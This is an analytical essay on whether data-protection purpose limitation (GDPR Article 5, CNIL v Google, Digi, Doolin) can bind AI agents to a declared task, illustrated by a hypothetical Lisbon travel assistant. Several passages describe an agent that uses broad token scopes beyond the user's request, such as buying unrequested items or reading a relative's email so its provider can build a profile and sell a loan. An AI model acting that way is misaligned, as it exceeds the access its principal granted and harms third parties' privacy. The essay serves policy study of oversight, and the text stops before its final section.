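# Can an AI agent be held to a declared purpose? Evidence from privacy law

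## What it means to bind an agent to a purpose

Under the data protection principle of purpose limitation, an organisation that collects personal data must state its purpose and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. Researchers who work on AI agents now propose a similar condition. A person or company would give an agent access to data, tools or money for one declared purpose, and the agent would be allowed to use that access only for that purpose. Privacy law has included conditions of this kind for about fifty years, and their record is relevant to whether they could hold an agent to its task or would mostly have little effect in practice.

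The AEPD, Spain's data protection authority, defines an AI agent as an AI system that "uses language models to meet a goal" (*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection*, 2026). The agent pursues the goal by choosing and calling tools, such as email, a database or a payment service. Users typically name only the goal, and the agent decides the steps as it gathers information (Zhou and Zhang, *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, 2026). Two ways of reaching the same goal may involve different files and outside services, so it is hard to list in advance everything the agent will need.

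Software gets access through tokens, which are digital credentials that a program presents to show what it may reach. A token's scope is the list of operations and resources it permits, such as reading mail or exporting records. Companies often grant an agent a broad scope because they want its help with several kinds of work. As Zhu and Wang (2026) point out in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, a scope sets what the software may ever do, regardless of what the user has asked for today. An agent with scopes for both reading and exporting records can export a whole set of them when the user wanted a summary. A purpose-bound authorization, which is a grant of access valid only for a declared purpose or task, would prevent this. The declared purpose is the reason that the party requesting or granting access states in advance.

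### The rule in privacy law

Article 5(1)(b) of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (GDPR, 2016) sets two requirements. An organisation must have "specified, explicit and legitimate" purposes when it collects personal data, and it may not later use the data in ways incompatible with them. Lawyers call the first requirement purpose specification. The second allows compatible use, meaning later use for a different purpose that is close enough to the original one, judged by factors such as what the people concerned could reasonably expect. Research, statistics and archiving in the public interest count as compatible if the organisation applies safeguards.

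Other duties depend on the declared purpose. Under the same article, an organisation may hold only the data that its purposes require, and may keep them in identifiable form only for as long as those purposes require. *Opinion 03/2013 on purpose limitation* (2013), from the Article 29 Working Party, an independent European advisory body, therefore treats specifying the purpose as a precondition for the other duties. It also describes the principle as a limit on "mission creep" (also called purpose creep or function creep), the use of data beyond the purposes for which an organisation first collected them.

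The wording leaves open how precisely an organisation must state its purpose and when a later use is compatible with it. Von Grafenstein (2018) raises both questions in *The Principle of Purpose Limitation in Data Protection Laws* and notes that little research had examined the concept thoroughly. He came to the subject after advising more than 100 start-ups, whose founders were capable but could not reliably predict the next month. He wondered how they could say what they would want their data for. The same doubt applies to an agent that works out its plan as it goes.

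The rule has American as well as European roots. In 1973 a committee advising the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare proposed five principles of fair information practice in *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. Under the third, people must be able to stop an organisation from using information obtained for one purpose for another without their consent. The OECD's *Guidelines governing the protection of privacy and transborder flows of personal data* (1980) called for the purpose to be stated by the time of collection and again at each change, with exceptions for consent and legal authority. The OECD's 2013 revision kept that wording. The Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* (1981), known as Convention 108, put the ban on incompatible use into a treaty. The European Union's *Directive 95/46/EC* (1995),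 the forerunner of the GDPR, added that the purpose must be explicit. By then, the United States in practice applied the principles in earnest only to government and credit reporting (Hoofnagle, van der Sloot and Zuiderveen Borgesius, *The European Union general data protection regulation*, 2019), while Europe applied them to both public bodies and businesses.

### A trip to Lisbon

Suppose a traveller lets an AI assistant read her mailbox and calendar and use her payment card "to book a trip to Lisbon". The ICO (2026), the United Kingdom's data protection authority, foresees personal agents that pay for goods and book flights.

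The purpose is the reason the traveller gave access, which in this example is the trip. It is easy to confuse with three other things. A permission concerns what the agent may do, such as open a message or charge the card. An instruction is what the traveller has asked for, perhaps a flight on Friday morning. An intention is what an actor is really trying to achieve.

The card shows that a permission can allow much more than its purpose does. Permission to charge the card doesn't rule out buying a sofa; only the purpose does. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes the same problem in business, where an agent may hold a valid scope to issue refunds up to a set amount, but that scope leaves open whether it should issue a particular refund.

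An instruction can be narrower or wider than the purpose. If the traveller writes "see what flights cost in May", an agent that buys a ticket serves the purpose but exceeds the instruction. *Delegation Rights* (2026) likewise holds that permission to organise travel options should not automatically authorise purchases or cancellations. But she may write "and unsubscribe me from those newsletters while you're in there". That is a genuine instruction from the right person, but it has nothing to do with the Lisbon trip. Somebody then has to decide whether her message has changed the purpose or strayed from it.

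Intentions are harder, because outsiders cannot see them. The Article 29 Working Party warned that an organisation may claim one purpose and pursue another, and it held that the data's necessity and relevance should be measured against the actual purpose. For agents, Zhu and Wang avoid the difficulty by defining "expressed intent" as the request the user stated in a trusted channel, which in everyday language is an instruction. They set aside the user's "unobservable mental state". The choice is sensible for engineers, who need something that software can read, but it means that a system can enforce "intent" in this sense without establishing anyone's motives.

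Suppose the traveller's sister in Lisbon emails to say that her spare room is free in May and that she has just lost her job. The assistant opens the message to find out whether the traveller needs a hotel, which is what the access was for. Now suppose the company behind the assistant has it open the same message to build a profile of the family and sell them a loan. The mail server receives the same request with the same token both times, and the request is within scope. Reading the message is permitted in both cases, but the second reading serves a forbidden purpose. The difference becomes visible only in the downstream use, when the company does something with the contents that the server has lawfully released. Until then, an outsider may be unable to tell the two readings apart.

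### Three tests of enforcement

"Enforced" can mean several things when applied to a purpose, but three tests work for both statutes and software: whether anything can prevent a breach of the declared purpose, whether anyone can detect a breach that has happened, and whether a breach has consequences for somebody. A purpose that fails all three is nominal, meaning that deleting it would change nothing.

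Prevention needs an enforcement point, a place in the system that checks a request and can refuse it before it takes effect. In the Lisbon case, the card issuer could decline a payment to a furniture shop. Refusal is harder for the mail server, which would have to establish why the agent is requesting the sister's message. Telling the agent what it is for does not create an enforcement point. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that role prompts can steer an agent but do not by themselves set an enforceable boundary. In its example, a model given the role of research analyst may still be able to construct an order and request its execution.

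The 1995 European directive provided for some prevention but relied more on detection. One recital called for technical and organisational measures against unauthorised processing, both when a system is designed and while it is running. Organisations notified a supervisory authority of their purposes so that it could verify what they were doing. Another recital treated verification after the fact as generally sufficient. Only a small class of risky operations required a check beforehand.

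With an agent, detection mostly means reading logs. A log can be revealing in bulk. If the assistant opened four thousand messages and only a dozen mention Lisbon, someone should ask why it opened the rest. A log reveals much less about the sister's one email. Zhou and Zhang caution that completing a task successfully does not establish that the agent stayed within its authority, and a traveller who is happy with her hotel may never wonder what else her assistant read.

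A designer can choose to stop a breach or only record it. *Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a system that compares each action with a task declared at the start of the session. Its strict mode refuses any action that does not match. Its two milder modes allow the action and log or flag the mismatch, so they satisfy the second test at most.

The founding texts all provide for consequences. The HEW committee wanted criminal penalties and civil remedies, the OECD asked for adequate sanctions, and Convention 108 required its parties to establish them. The 1995 directive added compensation for damage. Yet Hoofnagle and colleagues describe both enforcement of the directive and compliance with it as poor. Large data companies faced fines that were often smaller than a year's pay for one entry-level engineer. In 2017 the French authority fined Facebook 150,000 euros, the maximum it could impose,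 for tracking users for advertising. The GDPR raised the fines sharply. A sanction written into law is therefore weak evidence on the third test, which depends on whether anyone imposes the sanction and whether the party at fault would notice it.

The tests also depend on one another. An organisation can't punish a breach that nobody has noticed, so where prevention and detection both fail, consequences fail too. But an organisation may log every breach and still do nothing about any of them, in which case its declared purpose is almost nominal.

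### Whom the purpose binds

In data protection law, the purpose binds the controller, the person or organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for complying with purpose limitation and requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance, so it has to keep evidence. The controller remains responsible when it hands the work to somebody else. The OECD's 1980 definition already covered a controller whose data were handled by "an agent on its behalf", by which the drafters meant a person or a firm.

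An organisation declares the purpose, but its staff access the data. The directive treated people who handle data under the controller's direct authority as part of the controller's operation, not as third parties. Yet a nurse who opens a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity is acting for a purpose that the hospital never declared. Some institutions therefore require users to give a reason for every search. This extends the obligation to the individual, who can lose a job for breaching it. However, the purpose tends to be self-asserted, meaning that nobody checks the stated reason against anything outside the requester's control.

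In its January 2026 report on AI agents, the ICO holds that organisations remain responsible for the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. It also worries that organisations will set purposes too broadly, to leave room for open-ended tasks. *Mind The Gap* (2026) objects that an agent does not spontaneously broaden its purpose, and that if it reaches data it does not need, a developer has failed to restrict its access. This seems right about who should answer for the failure, but is less convincing about what keeps the agent to its purpose. The paper treats the system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) as strictly binding, but a prompt only influences what the agent does. The objection also does not quite address the ICO's worry, which concerns the people who draft the purpose.

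Only software that blocks or records an agent's actions can bind the agent itself to a declared purpose. Fines and dismissals have to fall on a company or a person, and in the Lisbon case it is not obvious which. The directive exempted individuals who process data for purely personal or household reasons, and the GDPR kept that exemption. It probably covers the traveller's use of the assistant for her holiday, even though her mailbox is full of other people's data, but probably not the company that supplies the assistant. Whether that company is a controller, or a processor that handles data on someone else's behalf, may depend on how it built the product. The ICO lists the division of these roles along the supply chain among the new risks of agents.

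## How precisely a purpose has to be stated

The Article 29 Working Party explained the words "specified, explicit and legitimate" one by one in Opinion 03/2013, while the 1995 directive was still in force. The opinion was advisory, but its reasoning still applies because the GDPR kept the wording.

A purpose is specified if it is detailed enough for a reader to tell which uses of the data it includes and which it excludes. The organisation must specify the purpose before it collects any data, and must be able to show that it did. To be explicit, the purpose must also be stated so that the organisation's staff, its contractors, regulators and the people whose data it collects all understand it in the same way.

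To be legitimate, a purpose must have a legal ground under data protection law and also comply with all other law, including employment and consumer law. In one of the Working Party's examples, a business uses personalised coupons to charge white customers more than Asian ones, and tells customers only that loyalty card data "may be used for marketing purposes". Disclosing the price difference in the notice would not have made it lawful.

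The Working Party named four purposes that are usually too vague unless the organisation adds detail: "improving users' experience", "marketing purposes", "IT-security purposes" and "future research". The detail required depends on the context. A boutique that posts a paper catalogue to 200 customers can tell them that it will use their addresses only for the catalogue and that they can unsubscribe. An online retailer that profiles shoppers across Europe must explain how it processes their data and disclose its profiling criteria.

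A more detailed statement of purpose does not have to be longer. The Working Party thought that long, legalistic statements could be counterproductive, and recommended layered notices, with the main points first and the rest a click away. Later European guidance addressed individual words. Morgan Lewis' *GDPR* (2018), a law firm's summary, lists "may", "might", "some", "often" and "possible" among the qualifiers that organisations should avoid.

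### The decision against Google

In January 2019 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined Google 50 million euros, partly because its purposes were vague. The CNIL examined what a user sees when setting up an Android phone and creating a Google account. Its summary, republished by the European Data Protection Board as *The CNIL’s restricted committee imposes a financial penalty of 50 Million euros* (2019), reports that users sometimes needed five or six actions to reach relevant information. It also reports that the stated purposes were "too generic and vague", although Google was combining data from about twenty services.

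Hunton's *CNIL Fines Google €50 Million for Alleged GDPR Violations*, another law firm's summary, gives the descriptions at issue, which included providing personalised content and advertising, ensuring the security of services and products, and providing and developing services. The security wording is close to the "IT-security purposes" that the Working Party had rejected six years earlier.

According to the decision by the CNIL (2019), Google defended its layered notices by arguing that the first document gave a good overview and that the authority should judge the information as a whole, including pop-up reminders, an email after sign-up and a privacy dashboard. The CNIL acknowledged that Google had made progress but found the required information too scattered. European regulators had themselves recommended layered notices, so the objection was to how Google had built them.

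The CNIL also rejected the consent that Google relied on for personalised advertising. Users had to agree to all of the processing at once to create an account, and the setting for personalised ads was already ticked. The authority held that consent is specific only if people give it separately for each purpose. An assistant that asks users to approve access to a mailbox, a calendar and a payment card with one click could face the same objection if its provider relies on consent.

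France's highest administrative court, the Council of State (2020), upheld the CNIL's fine against Google. The fine was more than 300 times the 150,000 euros that the CNIL had imposed on Facebook in 2017, so a vague purpose can now lead to a large penalty. But the CNIL based the fine on the transparency and consent rules in Articles 6, 12 and 13 of the GDPR, not on the purpose limitation rule in Article 5. It punished Google much more for describing its uses of data poorly than for how broad they were. In principle, Google could fix these breaches by describing its uses better and asking for consent to each one separately, and could keep every use people agreed to.

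### Vagueness in ordinary privacy policies

Many organisations still do not state precise purposes. *Strategic Indeterminacy and Online Privacy Policies*, an analysis of 350 policies, argues that a considerable number of controllers use "strategic vagueness" about their purposes despite the GDPR. *Who's Watching You Zoom?* (2025) examined 1,831 policies for apps that work with the Zoom video-call service and found that 29% of their 43,467 statements about collecting data gave no specific purpose.

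Other policies list the data a company collects in one section and its purposes in another, so readers have to guess which purpose applies to which data. Half of the data practices that *Decoding the Legalese* (2026) extracted from corporate policies applied to all the data a company collected.

Silva, Mahanti and colleagues (2026), in *PrivSTRUCT*, compared 3,756 Android app privacy policies with the short data safety labels that developers fill in for the Google Play store. They counted a purpose as overstated if the policy claimed it for a type of data and the label did not. When policies relied on general lists of purposes, overstatement was 20.4% more likely for data that developers collected themselves and 9.7% more likely for data they shared. Developers write both documents, so a mismatch shows that the two disagree but not which one is true.

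*PolicyComp* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2023) analysed 10,042 Android app policies and flagged 48.29% of the data collection practices in them as overbroad. The percentage covers individual practices, such as collecting a user's location, rather than whole policies, and it measures unnecessary data collection rather than vague purposes. Many policies stated their purposes too unclearly for the researchers to test each practice against its own purpose, so their software looked for apps with similar functions and flagged a practice if few of those apps claimed it.

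This method can miss a practice that similar apps share. If every torch app collects location data, none of them stands out. The software's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 76% on a test set labelled by three doctoral students in law. The 48% is best read as a rough screening result, and the researchers left it to lawyers to decide whether any flagged practice was illegal.

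The companies that supply the models behind AI agents seem no more precise than other companies. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) found that their privacy policies were longer and vaguer than the general software policies measured in earlier studies, though vagueness fell slightly after 2023.

### The dilemma for agents

A company can fix a badly drafted policy. With agents there is an argument that no wording would work:

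- An agent is useful because it works out its own steps. A purpose narrow enough to settle every step in advance would exclude steps that nobody foresaw, and so would stop open-ended work.
- A purpose broad enough to admit every step that might turn out to be useful forbids almost nothing.
- Whoever drafts the purpose gains from breadth, since a broad purpose means fewer refusals and less risk of breaking one's own declaration. Much of the cost falls on other people.

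If all of this is true, declared purposes for agents will become broader until they are nominal.

A purpose can state the result and leave the steps open, so the claim about narrow purposes is too strong. The Working Party accepted such a purpose for a retail bank. In its view, "providing the financial services requested" gave most clients a clear idea of what the bank would do with their data, even though it listed no steps. The bank still had to define its purposes more precisely in its internal procedures. An agent's purpose needs similar detail, because an enforcement point checks single requests. A mail server cannot check a request against "a trip to Lisbon", but it could check one against "messages from airlines since March".

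A broad purpose can forbid a good deal when regulators apply the law, but it lets nearly everything through at the moment of access. The Working Party held that a controller who states a purpose badly does not gain the right to use the data as it likes, and that regulators should reconstruct the actual purpose from the facts and from what people could reasonably expect. It also doubted that the bank gained any freedom by adding general purposes, such as preventing fraud, to its terms and conditions. But a person has to reconstruct the purpose, usually after the event and with evidence, whereas an enforcement point has to decide at once, often with little more than the declared words and the request.

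The most direct evidence concerns incentives. The developer of a dictionary app with more than a million installs told Zhou and colleagues that it is always better to overstate what an app collects. The developer was talking about data, but the same reasoning applies to purposes. A company that declares too little can be caught in a false statement, but declaring too much usually carries no risk until somebody objects. The Working Party warned that if regulators compared new uses only with the written text, controllers would draft in increasingly legalistic terms to leave room for new uses.

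Some of this breadth, however, is careless rather than strategic. Zhou and colleagues wrote to 2,000 developers about their findings, and 39 of the 52 who replied accepted them and took action, for instance by removing the practices. Developers who answer such letters are probably more conscientious than average, so the replies don't show how common carelessness is.

The incentives would also change if the person who grants access wrote the purpose. The Lisbon traveller has reason to be careful because she is risking her own money. But in practice she will probably accept whatever wording the company offers, and her sister, whose email is in the mailbox, has no part in drafting it.

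### Three declarations for the Lisbon trip

The table applies three possible declarations, read literally, to four things the assistant might do.

| Action | "Assist the user" | "Arrange travel" | "Book one return flight and hotel under 900 euros" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a sofa | Allowed, if she might want one | Refused | Refused |
| Book a weekend in Rome | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Buy a new ticket after the airline cancels the first | Allowed | Allowed | Refused |
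| Open the sister's email about her spare room | Allowed | Unclear | Unclear |

Like "improving users' experience", "assist the user" fails because it is hard to name an action that it excludes. Even the company that reads the sister's email to sell the family a loan could call this assistance.

"Arrange travel" at least rules out the sofa. A regulator might accept it, as the Working Party accepted the bank's main purpose, because most people would understand roughly what it covers. But it does not limit the assistant to Lisbon or to a single trip, and it has no end date, so the assistant could keep reading the mailbox for years.

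A card issuer could enforce much of the third declaration by counting payments, adding them up and checking what kind of business receives them, but the declaration is less precise than it looks. It omits the destination and leaves unclear whether the 900 euros cover the flight and hotel together. It also blocks the replacement ticket, which the traveller would obviously want.

A purpose can also be narrow for one tool and almost unlimited for another. This one is precise only about the card. It limits use of the mail server hardly more than "arrange travel" would, because the assistant still has to open the sister's message to learn that it bears on the hotel booking.

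An agent with a narrow purpose can still finish its work if it can stop and ask for permission to go further. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its January 2026 report, gives the example of an agent that makes purchases up to a set amount and seeks permission above it. The traveller whose flight was cancelled would then have to answer one message on her phone. But if the agent asks too often, she loses the convenience and may start approving requests without reading them.

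### What regulators ask of agents

The ICO advises organisations to specify a purpose for each stage of processing, both when developing an agent and when using it. Organisations need a justifiable reason to give the agent access to information and should not do so "just because it might be useful in the future".

The ICO means stages in the life of a system, but a single task could be divided in the same way. The Working Party suggested something similar in 2013, when it divided the handling of a claim for social benefits into verifying identity, checking eligibility and consulting other agencies' records. The Lisbon trip could be divided into finding free dates, comparing fares and paying, and the agent needs neither the mailbox nor the card to compare fares. The overall purpose could then stay fairly broad, while the agent had access at each stage only to what that stage required.

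This weakens the dilemma considerably, but only if someone other than the agent defines the stages. If the agent plans as it goes and states each stage's purpose itself, a misunderstanding of the task would lead it to give plausible purposes for the wrong steps.

The people and organisations the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access an agent should have. Many wanted users to choose in advance which information an agent may reach for a specific purpose, and some thought users might allow more access once the system had proved reliable. Others preferred wide access from the start, because an agent with more context performs better and gives more personal results. This is the most reasonable case for broad access, because its supporters want the product to work and aren't trying to hide what it does.

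Even a well-drafted purpose may not reveal that an agent will use sensitive information. The ICO warns that an agent may infer such information and use it in a decision even when its purpose does not involve any. An assistant told to "book a hotel" in Lisbon might infer from old messages that the traveller has a heart condition and choose a hotel near a hospital, which she would not have expected from that instruction.

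In guidelines published in February 2026, the AEPD treats an agent as a means of processing data. One agent can serve several processing activities, and a single activity can combine an agent with other software and human staff. Running an AI assistant is therefore not a purpose in itself, and an organisation has to state what it is using the assistant for in each case. The AEPD lists the lack of a policy on access to organisational and user data as a threat. Under the rule of data minimisation, an organisation may use only the data its purpose requires. The AEPD's measures for this include access policies, a catalogue of the data and filters on data streams. It also proposes dividing an agent's memory into compartments, which could keep information from one task out of the next.

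Both documents are guidance, not rulings. The AEPD declined to assess any specific processing operation and excluded domestic use of agents, so its guidelines do not cover the traveller herself. The ICO intends to clarify its expectations for agents in a code of practice on AI and automated decision-making. It is still unclear how either authority would judge "arrange travel" in an actual case.

### Whether anyone can fix a purpose in advance

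Some critics think that better drafting would not solve the problem. As Hoofnagle and colleagues point out, machine learning looks for patterns that nobody anticipated, so an organisation may not know how it can use its data until it has analysed them. Many enthusiasts for big data concluded that purpose limitation was outdated and should be dropped. In 2016 the Dutch legal scholars Lokke Moerel and Corien Prins developed a more careful version of this view, proposing to drop the original purpose as a separate test and ask whether an organisation has a legitimate interest in each collection and use. The EU still kept the rule in the GDPR, which Hoofnagle and colleagues call a political choice in favour of privacy and data protection, but that choice did not answer the critics' objection.

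The objection applies less to agents than to data mining. A company that mines data may collect it first and find a purpose later. With an agent, the goal usually comes first. The traveller knows she wants to go to Lisbon before the assistant opens any messages, though she cannot foresee what steps it will take to arrange the trip. The objection applies fully, however, if the company keeps what the assistant has learned about her and looks for other uses for it.

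Michèle Finck and Asia Biega defend the rule for data-driven systems in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021). They agree that "improving user experience", which describes what many personalisation and profiling systems do, is too broad. They propose stating the purpose in more detail or in layers. An organisation may group related operations under one overall purpose, but that purpose should not cover uses that are only remotely connected.

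Finck and Biega defend purpose limitation, but apart from the requirement of legitimacy, they regard it as essentially procedural, a "mindfulness exercise" that makes organisations think about how they use personal data and be open about it. An organisation could do this exercise conscientiously and still declare twenty purposes. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025), whose text predates the GDPR, also finds the principle less strict than it might seem, because cunningly phrased requests for consent can reduce its value. It still says the principle could protect people against unexpected uses of their data.

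The philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Hannah Ruschemeier would make the rule stricter. They accept that the rule in its present form is often impossible to enforce against AI, and propose applying it to trained models as well as to data. Whoever trains a model would have to state its purpose and could use the model only for that. The proposal suits a model that a hospital trains to read scans and that an insurer might later want to use to set premiums. It is less helpful for the general-purpose language model behind the Lisbon assistant. The model's maker sells it for almost any kind of work, so an honest statement of its purpose would be about as broad as "assist the user". For an agent built on such a model, a purpose narrow enough to rule anything out has to come from the particular task.

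## When a new use counts as compatible with the old purpose

However well an organisation drafts its purpose, it will eventually want to use the data for something else. Article 5 of the GDPR prohibits only uses that are incompatible with the original purpose, and Article 6(4) lists five factors that a controller must consider before it treats a new use as compatible. If the new use is compatible, the controller can rely on the legal ground it already had for collecting the data.

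The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), held in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022), or *Digi*, that the question of compatibility arises only when the new purpose differs from the original one. The Article 29 Working Party illustrated compatibility with an online shop that delivers a weekly box of organic vegetables. The shop can use a customer's address every week without further analysis, because she ordered the deliveries. It has to examine the new use if it wants to send her personalised offers for dairy products or pass her details to a new butcher in the area. If it secretly gives bigger discounts to people with Windows computers than to people with Apple ones, it hardly needs any analysis to see that the use is incompatible, because a reasonable customer would object.

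### The five factors

The first factor in Article 6(4) is the link between the two purposes. The CJEU looks for a "specific, logical and sufficiently close link", and the Working Party had already advised regulators to compare the substance of the purposes and not just their wording. In the Working Party's smart meter examples, a network operator collects electricity readings so that it can supply energy and charge for it. Searching the readings for signs of tampering is part of that purpose, but a tax office that searches them for people living in supposedly empty flats has an unrelated one.

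The context of collection also matters, especially the relationship between the controller and the people whose data it collects. Recital 50 of the GDPR adds those people's reasonable expectations as a factor. The Working Party considers a surprising use more likely to be incompatible, and says the assessment should be stricter if people had little choice about handing over their data. It gives the example of a bus company that breath-tests its drivers before each shift and, without telling them, uses the recorded times to check whether they were punctual. It also suggests that people may expect stricter confidentiality from services such as email and diaries, which a personal assistant has to read.

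The more sensitive the data, the fewer new uses count as compatible. Article 6(4) mentions criminal records and the special categories in Article 9, which include health, religion and political opinions. The Working Party would add location data and communications. Ordinary data can also become sensitive through inference. A chocolate bar on a till receipt reveals little, but a supermarket that mines years of receipts to find customers who eat or drink too much has produced something close to a health record.

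Consequences can count for or against a new use. In another of the Working Party's examples, a vehicle registry gives a manufacturer the addresses of people whose cars have a dangerous fault. The owners benefit, and a contract forbids the manufacturer to use the addresses for marketing, so the use is likely to be compatible. Distress counts as a consequence even if nobody loses money, and an uncertain effect weighs against the controller. A less intrusive alternative also weighs against the controller. For example, a school that sends pupils' contact details to a charity running internet safety classes has a good aim, but it could have told the parents about the classes itself.

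Safeguards come last in the list and can make up for weaknesses in the other factors. Article 6(4) mentions encryption and pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes. The Working Party also counts clear notice and a chance to object. It thought a phone company could use its customers' locations to help a transport department find roads where drivers speed, even though customers would not expect this, as long as the company effectively anonymised the data first.

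The GDPR assigns no weights to the factors and does not present the list as complete. The Working Party used its 22 examples to illustrate a way of thinking and cautioned that a change in the facts could reverse the result. Two careful controllers could therefore reach different answers about the same use, and neither would have an obvious way to show the other was wrong.

### Consent, statutes and research

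A controller can skip the compatibility test if the people concerned genuinely consent to the new use. The Working Party read the 1995 directive more strictly. Under its reading, consent could help to compensate for a change of purpose, but a new legal ground could not by itself make an incompatible use lawful. It used two contrasting examples to show when consent is genuine. A trekking guide asked each client to sign a form before he put their holiday photos on his website, and he respected the wishes of those who refused. A photo-sharing site gave users 30 days to remove their pictures or "consent" to any use of them, although it had promised that users would decide who saw their photos and many had no good alternative to the site.

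EU or national law can also allow a new use without the compatibility test, if the law is a necessary and proportionate way to protect interests such as public security. The Working Party considered it incompatible for airlines to pass booking details to the US authorities for counter-terrorism, and said that only legislation meeting strict conditions could permit it. Legislators can also decide in advance which purposes are compatible, as the United Kingdom has done with a statutory list. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), the CJEU considered a court's power to order disclosure for a new purpose.

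A controller that relies on Article 5's presumption in favour of research, statistics and archiving still needs safeguards. The Working Party denied that a similar provision in the directive gave researchers a general authorisation to reuse data. The main safeguard it proposed was "functional separation", which means that nobody may use the research data to make decisions about the individuals they describe. The Working Party read "statistical purposes" broadly enough to include website analytics and market research. A company that supplies AI assistants could therefore argue that counting failed bookings is a statistical use, but the argument would fail if the company used the results to decide what to offer a particular customer.

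### Digi and the forgotten test database

After a server fault in April 2018, Digi, a leading Hungarian internet and television provider, copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database to run tests and correct errors. It then forgot to delete the copy. In September 2019 an ethical hacker, someone who looks for security flaws to report them, gained access to data on about 322,000 people and sent Digi a line from the test database as proof. Digi fixed the flaw, deleted the database and notified the Hungarian data protection authority. The authority fined Digi for breaching both purpose limitation and storage limitation, the rule on how long a controller may keep identifiable data.

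Digi argued that it had made the copy to keep subscribers' data available while it repaired the fault, so its purpose had never changed. The authority replied that testing was a separate purpose. The CJEU told the Hungarian court to judge the copy by the purpose of testing and correcting errors. But it found a specific link between this purpose and the original one, because errors in the subscriber database could harm the service customers had given their data to obtain. Customers could also reasonably expect their provider to fix such errors. Nothing in the file suggested that the data were sensitive, that the testing had harmed anyone or that safeguards were missing, though the CJEU left the Hungarian court to verify this.

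Keeping the copy for so long broke a separate rule, storage limitation. A controller has to comply with all the principles in Article 5, and this one allowed Digi to keep the copy only as long as the tests and corrections required. Digi said that it had left the database in place by mistake, but the CJEU held that this was irrelevant. Permission based on a compatible purpose therefore ends once that purpose is fulfilled, even if the controller forgets to delete the data.

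The Budapest court then annulled the finding on purpose limitation and upheld the one on storage, and the authority reduced the fine by a fifth. According to Halász, in *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action*, the court also thought that satisfying even one of the factors might be enough. That view is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's judgment, which requires controllers to take all five into account, and it may have made the case look easier than it was. Halász reports that when the authority set the new fine, it criticised Digi for inadequate encryption and for a vulnerability that had been known for nine years. Both points bear on safeguards, and a judge who weighed them might still have accepted the testing, but with less confidence.

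### Doolin and the tea-room camera

In November 2015 staff at a Dublin hospice found a threatening message about ISIS carved into a table in their tea room. On police advice, managers reviewed three days of footage from the security camera outside the door. The footage showed Cormac Doolin, a craftsman's mate, going in for long breaks, though nobody suggested he had carved the message, as Irish Legal News' *Court of Appeal* recounts. He agreed that he had taken breaks of 45 to 55 minutes, and the hospice disciplined him.

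Under the hospice's policy, the camera's purpose was to prevent crime and promote staff security and public safety. Doolin accepted that his managers could look for the person who had carved the table. But he objected when they used what they saw to discipline him, and he complained to the Irish data protection authority.

The authority rejected his complaint because it saw only one use of the footage. McCann FitzGerald's *At Cross-Purposes* quotes the authority's finding that the hospice had carried out a "limited viewing", exclusively for security. The information might later have served a disciplinary purpose, but in the authority's view the hospice had not processed the images again. This reasoning counts only the images as data and ignores what managers learned from them. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant that opened an email once, for a good reason, could use the contents for anything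 afterwards.

The Circuit Court dismissed Doolin's appeal in 2019 on a different ground. According to Arthur Cox's *When one thing leads to another* (2022), the court reasoned that he had admitted breaching security by taking unauthorised breaks, so disciplining him served the purpose of security. The High Court reversed that decision in February 2020. The Data Protection Commission's *Doolin v. DPC* records that the High Court found no evidence that the hospice had disciplined him for security reasons, and held that the authority had erred in law by denying that any further processing had occurred.

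In 2022, the Court of Appeal agreed with the High Court. It counted at least three instances of processing: the camera recorded Doolin, managers viewed the recording, and an investigator put Doolin's entry and exit times into a report. It also found "plainly two investigations", or at least one investigation into two matters. The report's title, as reproduced by the law firm A&L Goodbody, referred to Doolin entering the tea room "at unauthorised times". The report made no finding about the graffiti.

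The difference in purpose did not decide the case, because a new purpose can still be compatible with the old one. Arthur Cox notes that the High Court had not explicitly analysed compatibility. The Court of Appeal did, under Irish legislation that predated the GDPR. It consulted the Working Party's opinion because neither the CJEU nor the Irish courts had yet decided the issue. The opinion contains a very similar example, in which a company's security camera catches a receptionist smoking and chatting when she should be answering the phone. The judges found that the hospice had never told Doolin it might use the footage for discipline, and that he had no reason to expect it. The use was incompatible and therefore unlawful. According to Conaty (2022), in *Subjects’ data and GDPR*, the court would have taken a different view if the camera had caught him carving the table, or if he had been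 a security guard away from his post.

The regulator and the courts disagreed mostly about what counts as a use and how many purposes the hospice had, which are questions that come before the five factors. When the Court of Appeal reached the factors, it relied mostly on reasonable expectations, which an employer can change. During the graffiti investigation, the hospice amended its policy to allow discipline if staff viewing footage for security happened to notice misconduct. Decisis' *CCTV footage was unlawfully further processed in disciplinary action*, a summary of the High Court's judgment, reports the view that using footage for a purpose clearly identified before collection is likely to be uncontroversial, if the purpose is otherwise lawful. The incentives that affect how an employer words its original purpose therefore also affect the compatibility test.

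Expectations can also come from practice. Conaty describes an emergency-vehicle driver whose employer checked his overtime claims against the system it used to dispatch vehicles, and rejected one that did not match. The employer had no written policy on this, but it asked for dispatch numbers on its claim form, so the Irish authority concluded that drivers knew about the checks. The authority found the use compatible, also taking into account that the employer had a duty to verify claims and no other way to do so.

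### Three choices on the Lisbon trip

The Lisbon traveller gave her assistant access "to book a trip to Lisbon". If the exemption for household use covers her, Article 6(4) does not legally govern what the assistant does on her behalf, but its factors still help to judge whether the assistant has kept to that purpose. The factors apply directly to the company behind the assistant if the company uses her data for its own purposes.

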